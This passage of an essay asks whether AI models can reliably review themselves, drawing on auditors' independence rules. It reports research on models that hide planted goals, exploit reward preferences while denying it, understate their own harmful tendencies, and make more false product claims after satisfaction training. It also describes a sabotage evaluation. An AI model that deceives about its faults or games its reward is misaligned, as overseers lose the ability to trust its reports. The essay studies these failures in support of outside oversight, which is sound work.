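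In these tests, the secret goal was in the model's instructions, so the model only had to be honest to report it. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model transcripts of the untrained model's work and questioned it about those, it did only a little worse at detecting hidden goals, so the information must have come largely from the transcripts. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to goals that a model acquires through training and cannot put into words. The training also made the model more likely to disregard its standing instructions when a user contradicted them.

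In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) worked with a fault that existed only in a model's weights. Other researchers had trained a Llama model to exploit invented preferences in its reward, such as a liking for answers that mention a country's population in brackets, and to deny doing so. Outsiders could not recognise the fault from the answers alone, because the preferences were fictional. Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to review the model's answers. It is switched on only for the review, so it cannot affect the answer.

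With the adapter, the model flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that showed the fault, and without it, none. The ordinary version of Llama, which had never learned the invented preferences, flagged 46.1 per cent. Part of the gap between 96.6 and 46.1 may come from the adapter's practice at reviewing, which the ordinary Llama lacked. But some reviews named the specific preference the model had exploited, which appeared in none of the adapter's training examples. That is hard to explain unless those reviews drew on information stored in the model's weights.

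The adapter also wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent of clean answers. Half the answers in the test were faulty, so most flags were right. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were faulty, the adapter would flag nearly all of them along with about 47 of the 990 clean ones. Only about one flag in six would then be right, so somebody would have to check each flag.

The reviewer in this experiment shares nearly all its weights with the model it reviews, so it would receive the lowest of the independence grades proposed for AI auditors. The shared weights also make it a valuable source of information. However, it would probably miss any fault that the model has no representation of, and Li and colleagues found something similar in their method. Training GPT-4.1 to report what it believed on hard questions it consistently got wrong made it more candid about hidden goals, while training it to report the correct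 answers to those questions mostly did not.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of one Llama model, each with a known behaviour such as playing down fire risks, and then trained a single adapter to make every version describe its own behaviour. They tested the adapter on 56 other versions that had hidden faults and had learned to deny them. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 described their fault correctly at least once, but an investigator would not know which description was correct. When an AI agent used the adapter to investigate these models and made ten guesses about each, it found the fault 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool.

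A model with 52 connected behaviours reported 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it. The adapter never elicited the objective behind them all, which was to get high scores from the program that graded the model in training. Similarly, a manager may give an auditor an accurate list of control failures that leaves out the reason for them.

### Reports that are wrong, trained or impossible to check

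These experiments implanted strong, unusual behaviours, but most questions about a model concern ordinary tendencies that nobody planted. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such tendencies in 12 models from six companies, using nine existing tests of behaviour such as reward hacking, lying under pressure and discrimination, and asked each model to predict its own rates. One test counted how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many school and university subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, but it often did.

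Across all the tests, a model's prediction of its own behaviour from a description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with its measured behaviour. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, and asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35. The best predictor was how the other models had behaved, at 0.53. Larger, newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

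These results are compatible with those of Vaugrante and colleagues, whose figure of 0.79 compares versions of a model that training had made very different. Blandfort and Pawar asked the finer question of which situations would make one model behave worse. They also made comparisons with other sources of information, which the earlier study lacked. A model may be able to report that it has become drastically more harmful, but one that has become slightly more inclined to flatter customers may describe only what assistants generally do.

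The errors also tend to favor the model. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Training may be responsible. In *Spilling the Beans*, questions about whether the model had done harm were the least effective at revealing hidden goals, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training made models reluctant to apply words like "harmful" to themselves.

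Training can also teach a model to follow rules that it cannot list when asked. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small Llama model to leave five ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. The share of dishes in which it avoided all five rose from 4 to about 90 per cent. Yet when asked to name ingredients that a chef would use but it would avoid, the model named on average only 0.16 of the five after one kind of training and 0.07 after another, down from 0.48 before the training. It was more accurate when asked which ingredients it would use itself. Those answers predicted its choices 87.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent for a guess based only on how often it left out each ingredient. The study covered one small model and one kind of rule, but it suggests that asking a model what it would do in a particular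 case gives better evidence than asking for its rules.

Some reports cannot be checked. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that what models say about their own consciousness depends more on what training rewarded than on any state inside them. A model trained to deny or to claim consciousness will do so whether or not it is conscious, so its statement is not evidence. An auditor who has only the managers' word on an important matter must disclose in the audit opinion that the evidence was insufficient, and an honest evaluator of an AI system would have to do the same.

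### What would corroborate a self-report

A tester can turn a specific admission into a prediction and test it. If a model reports that it rarely corrects customers who get a date wrong, the tester can write 200 conversations in which the customer gets a date wrong and count the corrections. If the model corrects only 30 of them, the report was right, and the evidence for it is now a test that someone else can reproduce.

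But the report may have been right only because many assistants behave this way. To check whether it drew on information specific to the model, the tester can ask the model the same question about AI assistants in general, and ask other models too, as Blandfort and Pawar did. This matters less when the tester is only deciding what to test, since a good guess about assistants in general is just as useful for that.

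Before giving weight to a model's denial, a tester needs to know how often the model denies faults it has. Testers can estimate that rate using versions with planted faults, like those Shenoy and colleagues built. If the method of questioning reveals only 16 of 52 known behaviours, a report of no further faults is very weak evidence that none exist. Planted faults may be easier or harder to report than natural ones, so the rate is only a rough guide.

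The FRC's principle that reliable representations do not reduce the need for other evidence is quite relevant here. A developer that sees a model's self-reports confirmed ten times will be tempted to stop checking them, and may also be tempted to train the model on those reports. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before the training.

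### Did the latest training make the model less honest?

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers product questions. Its developer trains it further on customers' ratings of its replies, then asks the new version whether this training made it less honest. The new version replies that it did not.

A model asked whether retraining changed it cannot answer from memory, because it has only its present weights and no record of how it used to reply. A better method is to ask the old and new versions the same question about themselves, each in a fresh context, since models tend to judge themselves more leniently when a question follows their own earlier replies. If both versions rate themselves as very honest, the developer has learned only that the model's description of itself did not change.

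A model's admission that it has become less honest is stronger evidence than its denial. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model that had become less honest would deny it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had not would deny it 98 per cent of the time. A developer who started at a 50 per cent chance that the model had become less honest should lower that estimate to about 48 per cent after a denial, but raise it to about 83 per cent after an admission. An admission still needs to be checked with tests, because models also report faults that they do not have.

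Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran the kind of test an outside tester would run. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B from before and after training on user satisfaction in 3,600 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, a customer wanted a certain feature, such as 5G in a phone. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or did not mention the feature. Another language model classified what the assistant told the customer.

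When the information did not mention the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it 20.9 per cent of the time before the training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. At the first pair of rates, in 500 of the shop's conversations about a feature missing from the listing, the old version would invent the feature about 105 times and the new one about 420 times. The tester can establish this without any statement from the model.

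These counts alone do not show whether the assistant had become dishonest or merely confused. Liang and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it took to be true. After the training, its claims to customers no longer followed those estimates closely. They concluded that the model had stopped reporting the truth more than it had lost track of it. The estimates are a kind of self-report, and they are informative because the tester could compare them with what the assistant told customers. Auditors use a letter about the directors' intentions in the same way.

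The tester would also have to show that the training caused the change. If the shop had rewritten the assistant's instructions in the same week, the new instructions might explain some of the false claims, so the tester must give both versions of the assistant the same instructions and questions. People should check a sample of the classifications, since the model that classifies the claims could share a fault with the assistant. The result would cover only questions about products, so honesty about refunds would need a separate test.

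The tester then concludes that the new version makes false claims about missing features about four times as often as the old one. The tester should also report that the assistant denied this and that the tests contradicted its denial, because the shop then has reason to distrust what this model says about its own honesty. The developer still decides whether to fix the new version or withdraw it, but customers who ask whether it is honest should get the tester's conclusion.

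## Independence rules for audits of AI systems

Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to write rules for audits of AI systems. Most of these rules exclude auditors who have a financial stake in the developer. Some also exclude people who helped build the system, which amounts to a ban on self-review. But the rules restrict people and organisations, and do not appear to limit which AI model an auditor may use.

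Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to check whether it followed its safety policy last year. The firm's staff own no shares in the developer and have never worked for it. They have to review 40,000 sessions in which the developer's model worked as a coding agent, so they use the same model to pick out the sessions that broke the policy. If the model did not recognise a breach while coding, it may not recognise it during the audit. Much of the audit is therefore self-review by the model, even though the firm is independent of the developer.

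### New York City's rule for hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Its rules define an independent auditor as a person or group that can judge everything in the audit objectively and impartially. They exclude anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor or has a significant financial interest in either.

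The exclusion for past involvement is stricter than IESBA's two-part test in one way, because it applies whether or not the auditor will evaluate the earlier work. For example, an engineer who designed only the tool's login page could not audit the tool for bias.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the city's definition concerns only who controls the auditor. This gap probably matters little in New York, because the core of the audit is a fixed calculation. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.75. Any competent program will get the same answer from the same data. The firm reviewing 40,000 sessions has no such formula, so its choice of model could change the result.

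### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and Article 43 provides two ways to show that a system meets them. Under internal control, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) checks its own system and documents. Under the other procedure, a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated) does the assessment. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, the provider uses internal control. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body unless they have followed recognised technical standards.

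Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors. Neither they nor the staff who carry out assessments may take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. These rules are close to the ban in financial auditing, but most providers will never have to hire a notified body. They only have to assess themselves, much as the managers of small American listed companies report on their own controls without an auditor's attestation.

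Ghanem and Al-Bander score internal control 1 out of 3 for who controls the auditor, and score a notified body 3, their grade for a reviewer that a third party appoints and pays. The 3 seems generous, and a 2 would fit better, because a provider can choose its notified body and normally pays the fee. They also note that Article 43 does not address whether the reviewer shares a model with the system under review, or who could have altered the evidence. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but does not require a log format that would reveal later tampering.

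These duties do not yet apply. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Annual audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, it is the first American law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500m, probably only a handful. The audits begin in 2028 and test whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and met other duties.

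Under the independence clause described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including access to people with expertise in the safety of frontier models.

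These conditions deal with self-interest and, as the law firms describe them, do not mention the auditor's earlier work. Suppose a consulting firm writes a developer's safety framework in 2027 for a fixed fee, then audits the developer's compliance with it in 2028. The firm owns no shares in the developer, its consulting contract has ended, and its audit fee is the same whatever it finds. Unless the state reads "financial interest" broadly, the firm seems to qualify. But it is badly placed to notice that the framework leaves out a serious risk. IESBA would see a self-review threat in the similar case of an audit firm that had designed the financial controls of a company it audits.

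The legislators anticipated that a model might mislead people. Hunton reports that a developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company could circumvent oversight. A developer must also report if a model deceives it, outside a controlled test, to evade controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the published summaries of the audit clause mention no rule against the auditor relying on that same model to read the records.

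According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency receive the full report of each audit, while the public gets a redacted summary. Officials therefore see more of these audits than readers have seen of outside reviews so far. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, were voluntary, and the company could remove unpublished information from the text.

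TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. TechNet's point about standards is a good one, because an auditor with vague criteria has more room to favour a client. Large accounting firms also sell consulting, so a rule on earlier work for a client would matter more for them than for a small firm that only does audits.

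### Registering auditors in California

A California bill on the registration of AI auditors became law in September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A 2025 version, analysed by a California State Assembly committee, covered audits that other state laws require an independent third party to perform. It defined an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. An automated summary of a March 2026 version, in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, lists a ban on conflicts of interest and a duty to follow industry standards.

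Under the 2025 definition, an AI model cannot be an auditor, so the ban on conflicts of interest applies only to the person or company that uses the model. A registered auditor could truthfully declare that she has no conflict and then have the developer's model assess its own work.

### Certification of a company's AI management

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. Certification covers a company's policies and procedures, such as how it approves a new system, and does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, which lists self-review as a threat to impartiality and gives the example of a body that certifies a management system after advising the client on it.

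AI certification has therefore adopted the auditing profession's concept of the self-review threat by name, but applies it only to people and organisations. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that ISO/IEC 42006 has no rule on whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the client's systems. They suggest that certifiers could start publishing their three grades without waiting for a new standard.

They see the same gap in the AI Risk Management Toolkit that the British government issued for public bodies in September 2026. One of its remedies is testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Suppose a council uses a model to sort housing applications, and officials from another department test it with a second copy of the same model. The council could record the remedy as applied and lower its risk score, even though the test might miss every fault the first copy missed.

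### How researchers describe AI audits

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits of how AI systems work together with other software, people and organisations. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6 per cent. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard. AI or robotic agents had a role in the audits in three documents (5.2 per cent).

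The review is weaker evidence about actual practice than these numbers suggest. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one, and Davis and colleagues searched for them in November 2024, before Illinois and California passed their laws. The review also covers only one kind of AI audit and mostly academic work. Still, it shows that researchers readily use the word "audit" for work that an accountant would call a self-assessment. Davis and colleagues think one reason is that the developer's staff already have the data and the model's internal settings, while an outsider has to ask for them.

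### Proposals for stricter independence

Access is also the best argument for internal reviews. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors can examine a developer's models, wider systems and management together, and keep monitoring them as they change. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on communications policy. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that companies' access to relevant material benefits their own assessments, but adds that pressure to publish these assessments may make them less rigorous.

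NTIA considers self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient", because companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. It wants auditors to check that the system was reviewed internally by someone who has enough authority and did not work directly on it. On this view, a company should have both independent internal review and outside auditors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judging that internal audit functions alone are "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance", even when they have some independence from product teams. Developers decide whether their own models are safe enough to release while competing to release them first, which can pressure safety staff to approve a model too soon. Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo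 Research, so they have a professional interest in more outside audits. Developers have a much larger interest in the result, so this does not weaken the argument about them.

Brundage and colleagues borrow heavily from accounting in their rules for outside auditors. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, the lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and people who move between developers and audit firms should observe a waiting period. They also want researchers to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

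AI auditors could find it hard to meet accounting's limit on fees from a single client. Accounting codes commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15 per cent and eleven to keep each below 10 per cent, and there may not be that many such developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other kinds of client.

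Because experts are scarce, they make a more doubtful concession. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, they would let a developer's recent employees join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Suppose a former employee built the software that monitors a model for misuse, and the audit firm hires him to examine that software because nobody else understands it so well. Even if he had sold his shares, he would be reviewing his own work. The exception would be safer if it barred former employees from examining anything they had helped to build.

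The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluations of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. Disclosure lets readers discount an evaluation, but it does not help evaluators see mistakes in their own earlier work.

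These proposals also leave room for a model to review itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and suggest that AI could summarise information too sensitive for a developer to share directly. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, the auditor is relying on evidence summarised by the system under audit. The auditor could avoid this by running another company's model on the developer's premises, so that the records stay there.

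Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a minimum of 2 on each of their three scales for audits of high-risk systems. An auditor's AI would then have to come from a different model family and vendor and use different tools. This would disqualify the firm that used the developer's model to review 40,000 sessions, although its staff were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the minimum as a placeholder until experiments show how many faults each arrangement finds.

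A rule like this also needs someone to check the grades. Certisyn, a company that provides verification services, applied the scales to its own published records and gave itself a grade of 2 for who controls the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that when a company awards itself a 2, that assessment is itself only grade 0.

### AI tools in financial audits and who signs

Financial auditors now also use AI tools, and their regulators have focused on supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the FRC reviewed the six largest British audit firms in 2025 and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and that five had no indicators for measuring the effect. In the United States, the PCAOB has stressed that people must still supervise what generative AI produces. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that both regulators could require firms to publish independence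 grades whenever an AI agent supplies audit evidence.

Responsibility for the audit opinion stays with people. In Britain, the partner who led the audit signs in their own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs and names the partner in a filing with the PCAOB. Ghanem and Al-Bander want a similar rule for AI audits. AI systems could gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion would have to issue it. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They also think a signature guards against a lead auditor merely fronting for a subcontractor, and the same reasoning would apply to one fronting for a model.

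Signing an audit makes the partner answerable for it, but does not help her find what the model overlooked. Suppose the developer's model flags 12 of the 40,000 sessions as breaches, and she reads all 12 carefully before she signs. She has supervised the model's output but knows nothing about the other 39,988 sessions. If 1 per cent of those are also breaches, the model has missed about 400. If she read 300 of the unflagged sessions, chosen at random, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

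## The argument from auditing to AI, premise by premise

Someone who wants to extend the rule on self-review from people to models, with auditing as the precedent, has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Other people may rely on a review only if somebody can show that the reviewer judges impartially.
2. Nobody can show this about a reviewer who checks his own work.
3. An AI system that assesses itself is such a reviewer.
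4. Its assessment should therefore not be the one that other people rely on.

The argument concerns what outsiders can establish, so it could be sound even if most models judged their own work fairly. Researchers have already published versions of it about companies. Goldfarb and colleagues compare AI developers with drug makers, which cannot approve their own drugs, and with companies that audit their own accounts. They conclude that credible evaluation requires "visible independence". Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust developers "checking their own homework", because this has worked badly in other industries. They add that auditing in other industries has failures to avoid as well as practices to copy. Neither paper settles whether the argument also applies to a model, as the third step asserts.

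### Reviews that readers can check for themselves

People often rely on a review without knowing whether the reviewer is impartial, because they can check it. Suppose the model that wrote the furniture maker's overtime program also produces fifty sample payslips, each with the hours worked and the contract clause that applies. The payroll clerk can recalculate all fifty by hand, so any bias the model has toward its own work won't affect the clerk's sums.

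But the model chose the fifty payslips. If none of them includes a public holiday, the clerk will find every one correct and the program will still underpay people. She can check the arithmetic without trusting the model, but unless she chooses the sample herself, she has to trust the model to have chosen a fair one. Ghanem and Al-Bander make a related point about fixed checking programs that anyone can rerun on any machine. Such a program doesn't share a model with the system it checks, but it tests only what its author thought to test.

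The first step is therefore true only for readers who cannot repeat the reviewer's choices. Audits exist mainly for such readers, but the IESBA code, as reprinted by ACCA, lets firms relax the independence requirements under certain conditions if the audit report restricts who may use and receive it. This is presumably because a few known readers can question the auditor before they rely on the audit.

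A more sceptical objection is that audits reassure people without telling them much. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes financial auditing as a "ritual of verification". If Power is right, a demand for visibly impartial reviewers might only bring the same ritual to AI. This doesn't defeat the argument, which treats impartiality as necessary for a review that others rely on, but not as enough to make the review good. Power's criticism applies better to regulators who would accept an independent signature in place of evidence.

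### Measuring a model's impartiality

The SEC judges auditors by their circumstances partly because nobody can observe an auditor's mind. Testers cannot observe a model's mind either, but they can run the model thousands of times and watch what it does.

Suppose a tester takes 2,000 programs that a model wrote and 2,000 similar programs by other authors, plants one fault in each, and has the model review all 4,000. If the model catches about 1,800 faults in each group, the tester has good evidence that it reviews its own work the same way it reviews other people's. With groups this large, the true gap between the two catch rates is probably no more than about two percentage points. No regulator could run such a test on a valuer, who would remember his own valuations and probably could not complete 2,000 of them in his career. The second step is therefore too strong, because somebody could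 show that a model reviews its own work impartially, at least for certain faults.

A test with planted faults covers only the kinds of fault that the tester thought to plant. Suppose these kinds make up 80 per cent of the faults that occur in practice, and the model catches 90 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the rest, which neither it nor the tester thinks of. Its real catch rate is then 74 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), although it scored 90 per cent on the test. The test also misses much of the risk of self-review. A planted fault is as likely to be in a stranger's program as in the model's own, whereas a model would often overlook in review the faults it makes unaided.

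The result also holds only for the setting that the tester used. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. The simulation seems to have been realistic, since models asked to tell its transcripts from records of real use did little better than chance. Even so, Souly and colleagues warn that they might not catch a model with a tendency to sabotage, because it might act only when confident of going unnoticed, or wait for some trigger. A model's leniency towards its own code is easier to test for, since it need not involve concealment. But that leniency depends on where the code appears in the conversation, so a test in fresh sessions would not show how the model reviews code in the session where it wrote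 it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose two rules that would make such tests harder to misread. An auditor's catch rate should appear beside its rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that flags everything catches every fault. Each important record should also state what it covers and what it leaves out. They cite a verification company that tracked 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In most cases the software had stopped at its size limit. Nobody had tampered with the records, but they could mislead anyone who took them to cover whole pages. Similarly, an accurate record of the test on 4,000 programs could mislead a reader who took it to cover every kind of fault.

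It also matters who controls the test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, argues that tests of whether a new model behaves as intended need reference points outside that model's control, and cites research on models that evade detectors. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on auditors' test materials, and suggest that auditors add marked data to reveal whether a developer has done so.

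When an outsider designs the test, runs it and keeps its contents secret, readers rely on the outsider's measurement as well as on the model, just as a shopper trusts a shop's scales because an inspector has tested them. A model could earn this kind of trust for narrow, repetitive reviews in which testers know the likely faults. It would have to earn that trust again after each update, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to AI systems can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

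### A reviewer with no fees, career or reputation

An auditor may go easy on a client to keep its fees. A model receives no fees, has no career to protect and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't care about its reputation. Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that the professional codes treat independence as a property of people and money, which might suggest that the codes have little to do with software.

This objection is not strong, because self-review requires only prior involvement, and the reviewer need not have anything to gain. A model that reviews a program it wrote is in the same position as the retired valuer who checks his own figure without pay.

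*aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a specialised model for judging whether chatbots are psychologically safe, gives the same reason for not using a chatbot vendor's own model as the judge. It attributes the failings of a judge from Google's Gemini family to the training that judge shared with the model under review, not to carelessness. The paper also claims that an independent judge corrected by a psychologist is the only defensible kind. This is less convincing, because the claim is about the paper's own product and a psychologist can have blind spots too.

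The blogger elmerdata, in *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, extends the point to cases that look more like self-interest, such as an AI system interviewing a job candidate whose hiring could affect whether the company keeps using the system. The conflict of interest "sits in the structure rather than in the psychology", because training and selection reward continued use whether or not the model wants anything. This is harder to establish than self-review, because it is easy to see that a model wrote a program, but showing that its training favours its continued use takes evidence.

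The third step applies less well when someone asks the model a general question about its own flaws, because the model has no earlier judgement to review. But the conclusion follows more directly in this case, because the model's answer is testimony from the party being examined, like managers' claims about their own controls.

### Reviewers who can lose a licence

Accounting codes bind people whom a professional body can strike off, a sanction that doesn't exist for AI models. This difference could be a reason for either a lighter or a stricter rule for models.

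The case for a lighter rule for AI is that punishment gives people a reason to hide mistakes. An accountant who reports a serious error in his own firm's valuation may lose the client, and perhaps his job or licence. A model faces no such penalty for reporting an error in its own code, so it may report errors more readily.

The case for a stricter rule is that punishment also deters people. IESBA counts disciplinary procedures, complaint systems and a duty to report breaches among the conditions that can affect how serious a threat is. None of these works on a model directly. Retraining can correct every copy of a model at once, so in that respect it is more thorough than striking off one accountant. But the developer decides whether to retrain, and may lose sales by admitting that the model needs it.

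For self-review, the stricter rule is better justified. Fear of losing a licence makes people careful about risks they can see, but it does little for a valuer who cannot see his mistake. IESBA bans self-review at public interest entities even though accountants can lose their licences, so having no licence to lose is no reason to trust a model more. If the model might also mislead people, the lack of a deterrent is a reason to trust it less.

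A model's mistakes also spread further. Suppose a thousand small companies each need an overtime program. If each hires a different bookkeeper and one in ten bookkeepers forgets public holidays, about a hundred companies underpay their staff. Someone may notice, because the other nine hundred got it right. If all thousand use one model that makes the same mistake, they all underpay, and no company can find the error by comparing its program with another's.

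The table shows how these and other differences affect the case for banning self-review by models.

| | Human auditor | AI model | Effect on the case for a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Remembers earlier work and can do few trials | Can review thousands of items, with or without a record of having written them | Weakens it for faults that testers can plant |
| Money | Earns fees and has a career | Earns nothing, but its developer does | Weakens it only if the developer has no say in the result |
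| Discipline | Can lose a licence | Only its developer or the person who signs can face a penalty | Strengthens it |
| Reach of a mistake | The auditor's own clients | Potentially every user of the model | Strengthens it |
| Second opinion from close by | A colleague with a different history | An instance with the same weights | Strengthens it |
| Second opinion from outside | Another firm, often at a high price | Another developer's model, often cheaply | Strengthens it, because a ban costs less |

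### When outsiders know less

The practical objection to the conclusion is that there may be nobody better to ask. Outside reviewers may know less about a new model than its developer does, charge more than a company can pay, or not exist. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, describe a small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Former employees may be unable to sell quickly because many of these companies are private. Goldfarb and colleagues note that regulators can demand evaluations but rarely have the expertise to design them.

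Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible and describe the lowest as the peak of current practice. Strong outside assurance about the most capable models is therefore not yet available. Asking the developer's staff instead of the model doesn't solve the problem, since they have jobs and often shares to protect.

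The argument's conclusion is that a company should not treat a model's assessment of its own work as final, but the company can still use that assessment to decide what to test. Suppose a model finds 70 per cent of the faults in its own work and an outsider, who knows less, finds 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they find 85 per cent. Even if the outsider finds nothing that the model missed, the company loses only the outsider's fee. Readers are worse off only if they mistake the model's approval for an outsider's.

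Accounting regulators have also had to deal with scarce experts. When a firm has only a few people who know enough to lead the audit of a public interest entity, a partner may stay beyond IESBA's usual seven years if an independent regulator has granted an exemption and set other requirements, such as regular outside review. A developer that announces that no outsider is qualified to assess its model, and then relies on the model's own assessment, has granted itself an exemption with no such requirements.

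Independence rules also differ between fields. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems in several fields for lessons about AI, found that only a minority of the systems require auditors to rotate, but all of the systems give auditors some access to confidential information. An AI regulator with few qualified auditors might therefore relax rotation rules before accepting limits on access.

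Another accounting remedy is to have someone else redo the work. Suppose the furniture maker sells shares to the public. Its auditors have been calculating its wages, which IESBA allowed while the company was private, but they must now stop. If an unacceptable threat remains, the audit firm and the company's board must agree on how to deal with it. Another firm can redo the wage calculations and take responsibility for them, as with forbidden work done before an audit firm's appointment. IESBA also suggests having another firm review or redo the affected audit work.

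*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Because self-evaluation can involve a conflict of interest, organisations would submit their scores with the settings and evidence behind them. An independent evaluator would review every submission and rerun 2 per cent of them, covering each organisation at least once per cycle and concentrating the remaining reruns on results near a veto. The small sample limits the work of rerunning, but 2 per cent of 1,000 submissions is 20, so covering more than 20 organisations would require a larger sample.

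The reruns also use the original evaluation materials. They would expose an organisation that invented its scores, but if the original grader was a model that missed faults in models from its own family, a rerun with the same grader would miss them too. The proposal would come closer to IESBA's remedy if the evaluator regraded the sample with people or a different model and took responsibility for the result.

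Sometimes there is no alternative to self-assessment. elmerdata compares this to the American courts' rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a conflict hear a case if every other judge has one too. Openness, written reasons and a chance of review then matter more than usual. The comparison supports disclosure, but a court has to decide its cases, while a developer can usually delay a release until somebody else has examined the model. The shortage of outside assessors may also ease, since Brundage and colleagues point out that enough demand for testing consumer products eventually produced qualified laboratories.

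### Which assessments deserve a flat ban

IESBA reserves its flat ban for public interest entities, and its reasons apply fairly well to AI. Under the code, as reprinted by ACCA, the public's interest in a company depends on factors such as its size, its obligations to the public, the number and kind of people with a stake in it, how easily others could replace it, and how far its failure would affect the wider economy. The ban also reflects what stakeholders expect of an auditor, and some evidence suggests that people have similar expectations about AI. Brundage and colleagues cite recent polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing.

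These standards do not justify banning the furniture maker's overtime program. The people it affects can speak to the payroll clerk, who can test it against a week for which the correct pay is known and correct any underpayment next month. Having another model review it would be a sensible safeguard.

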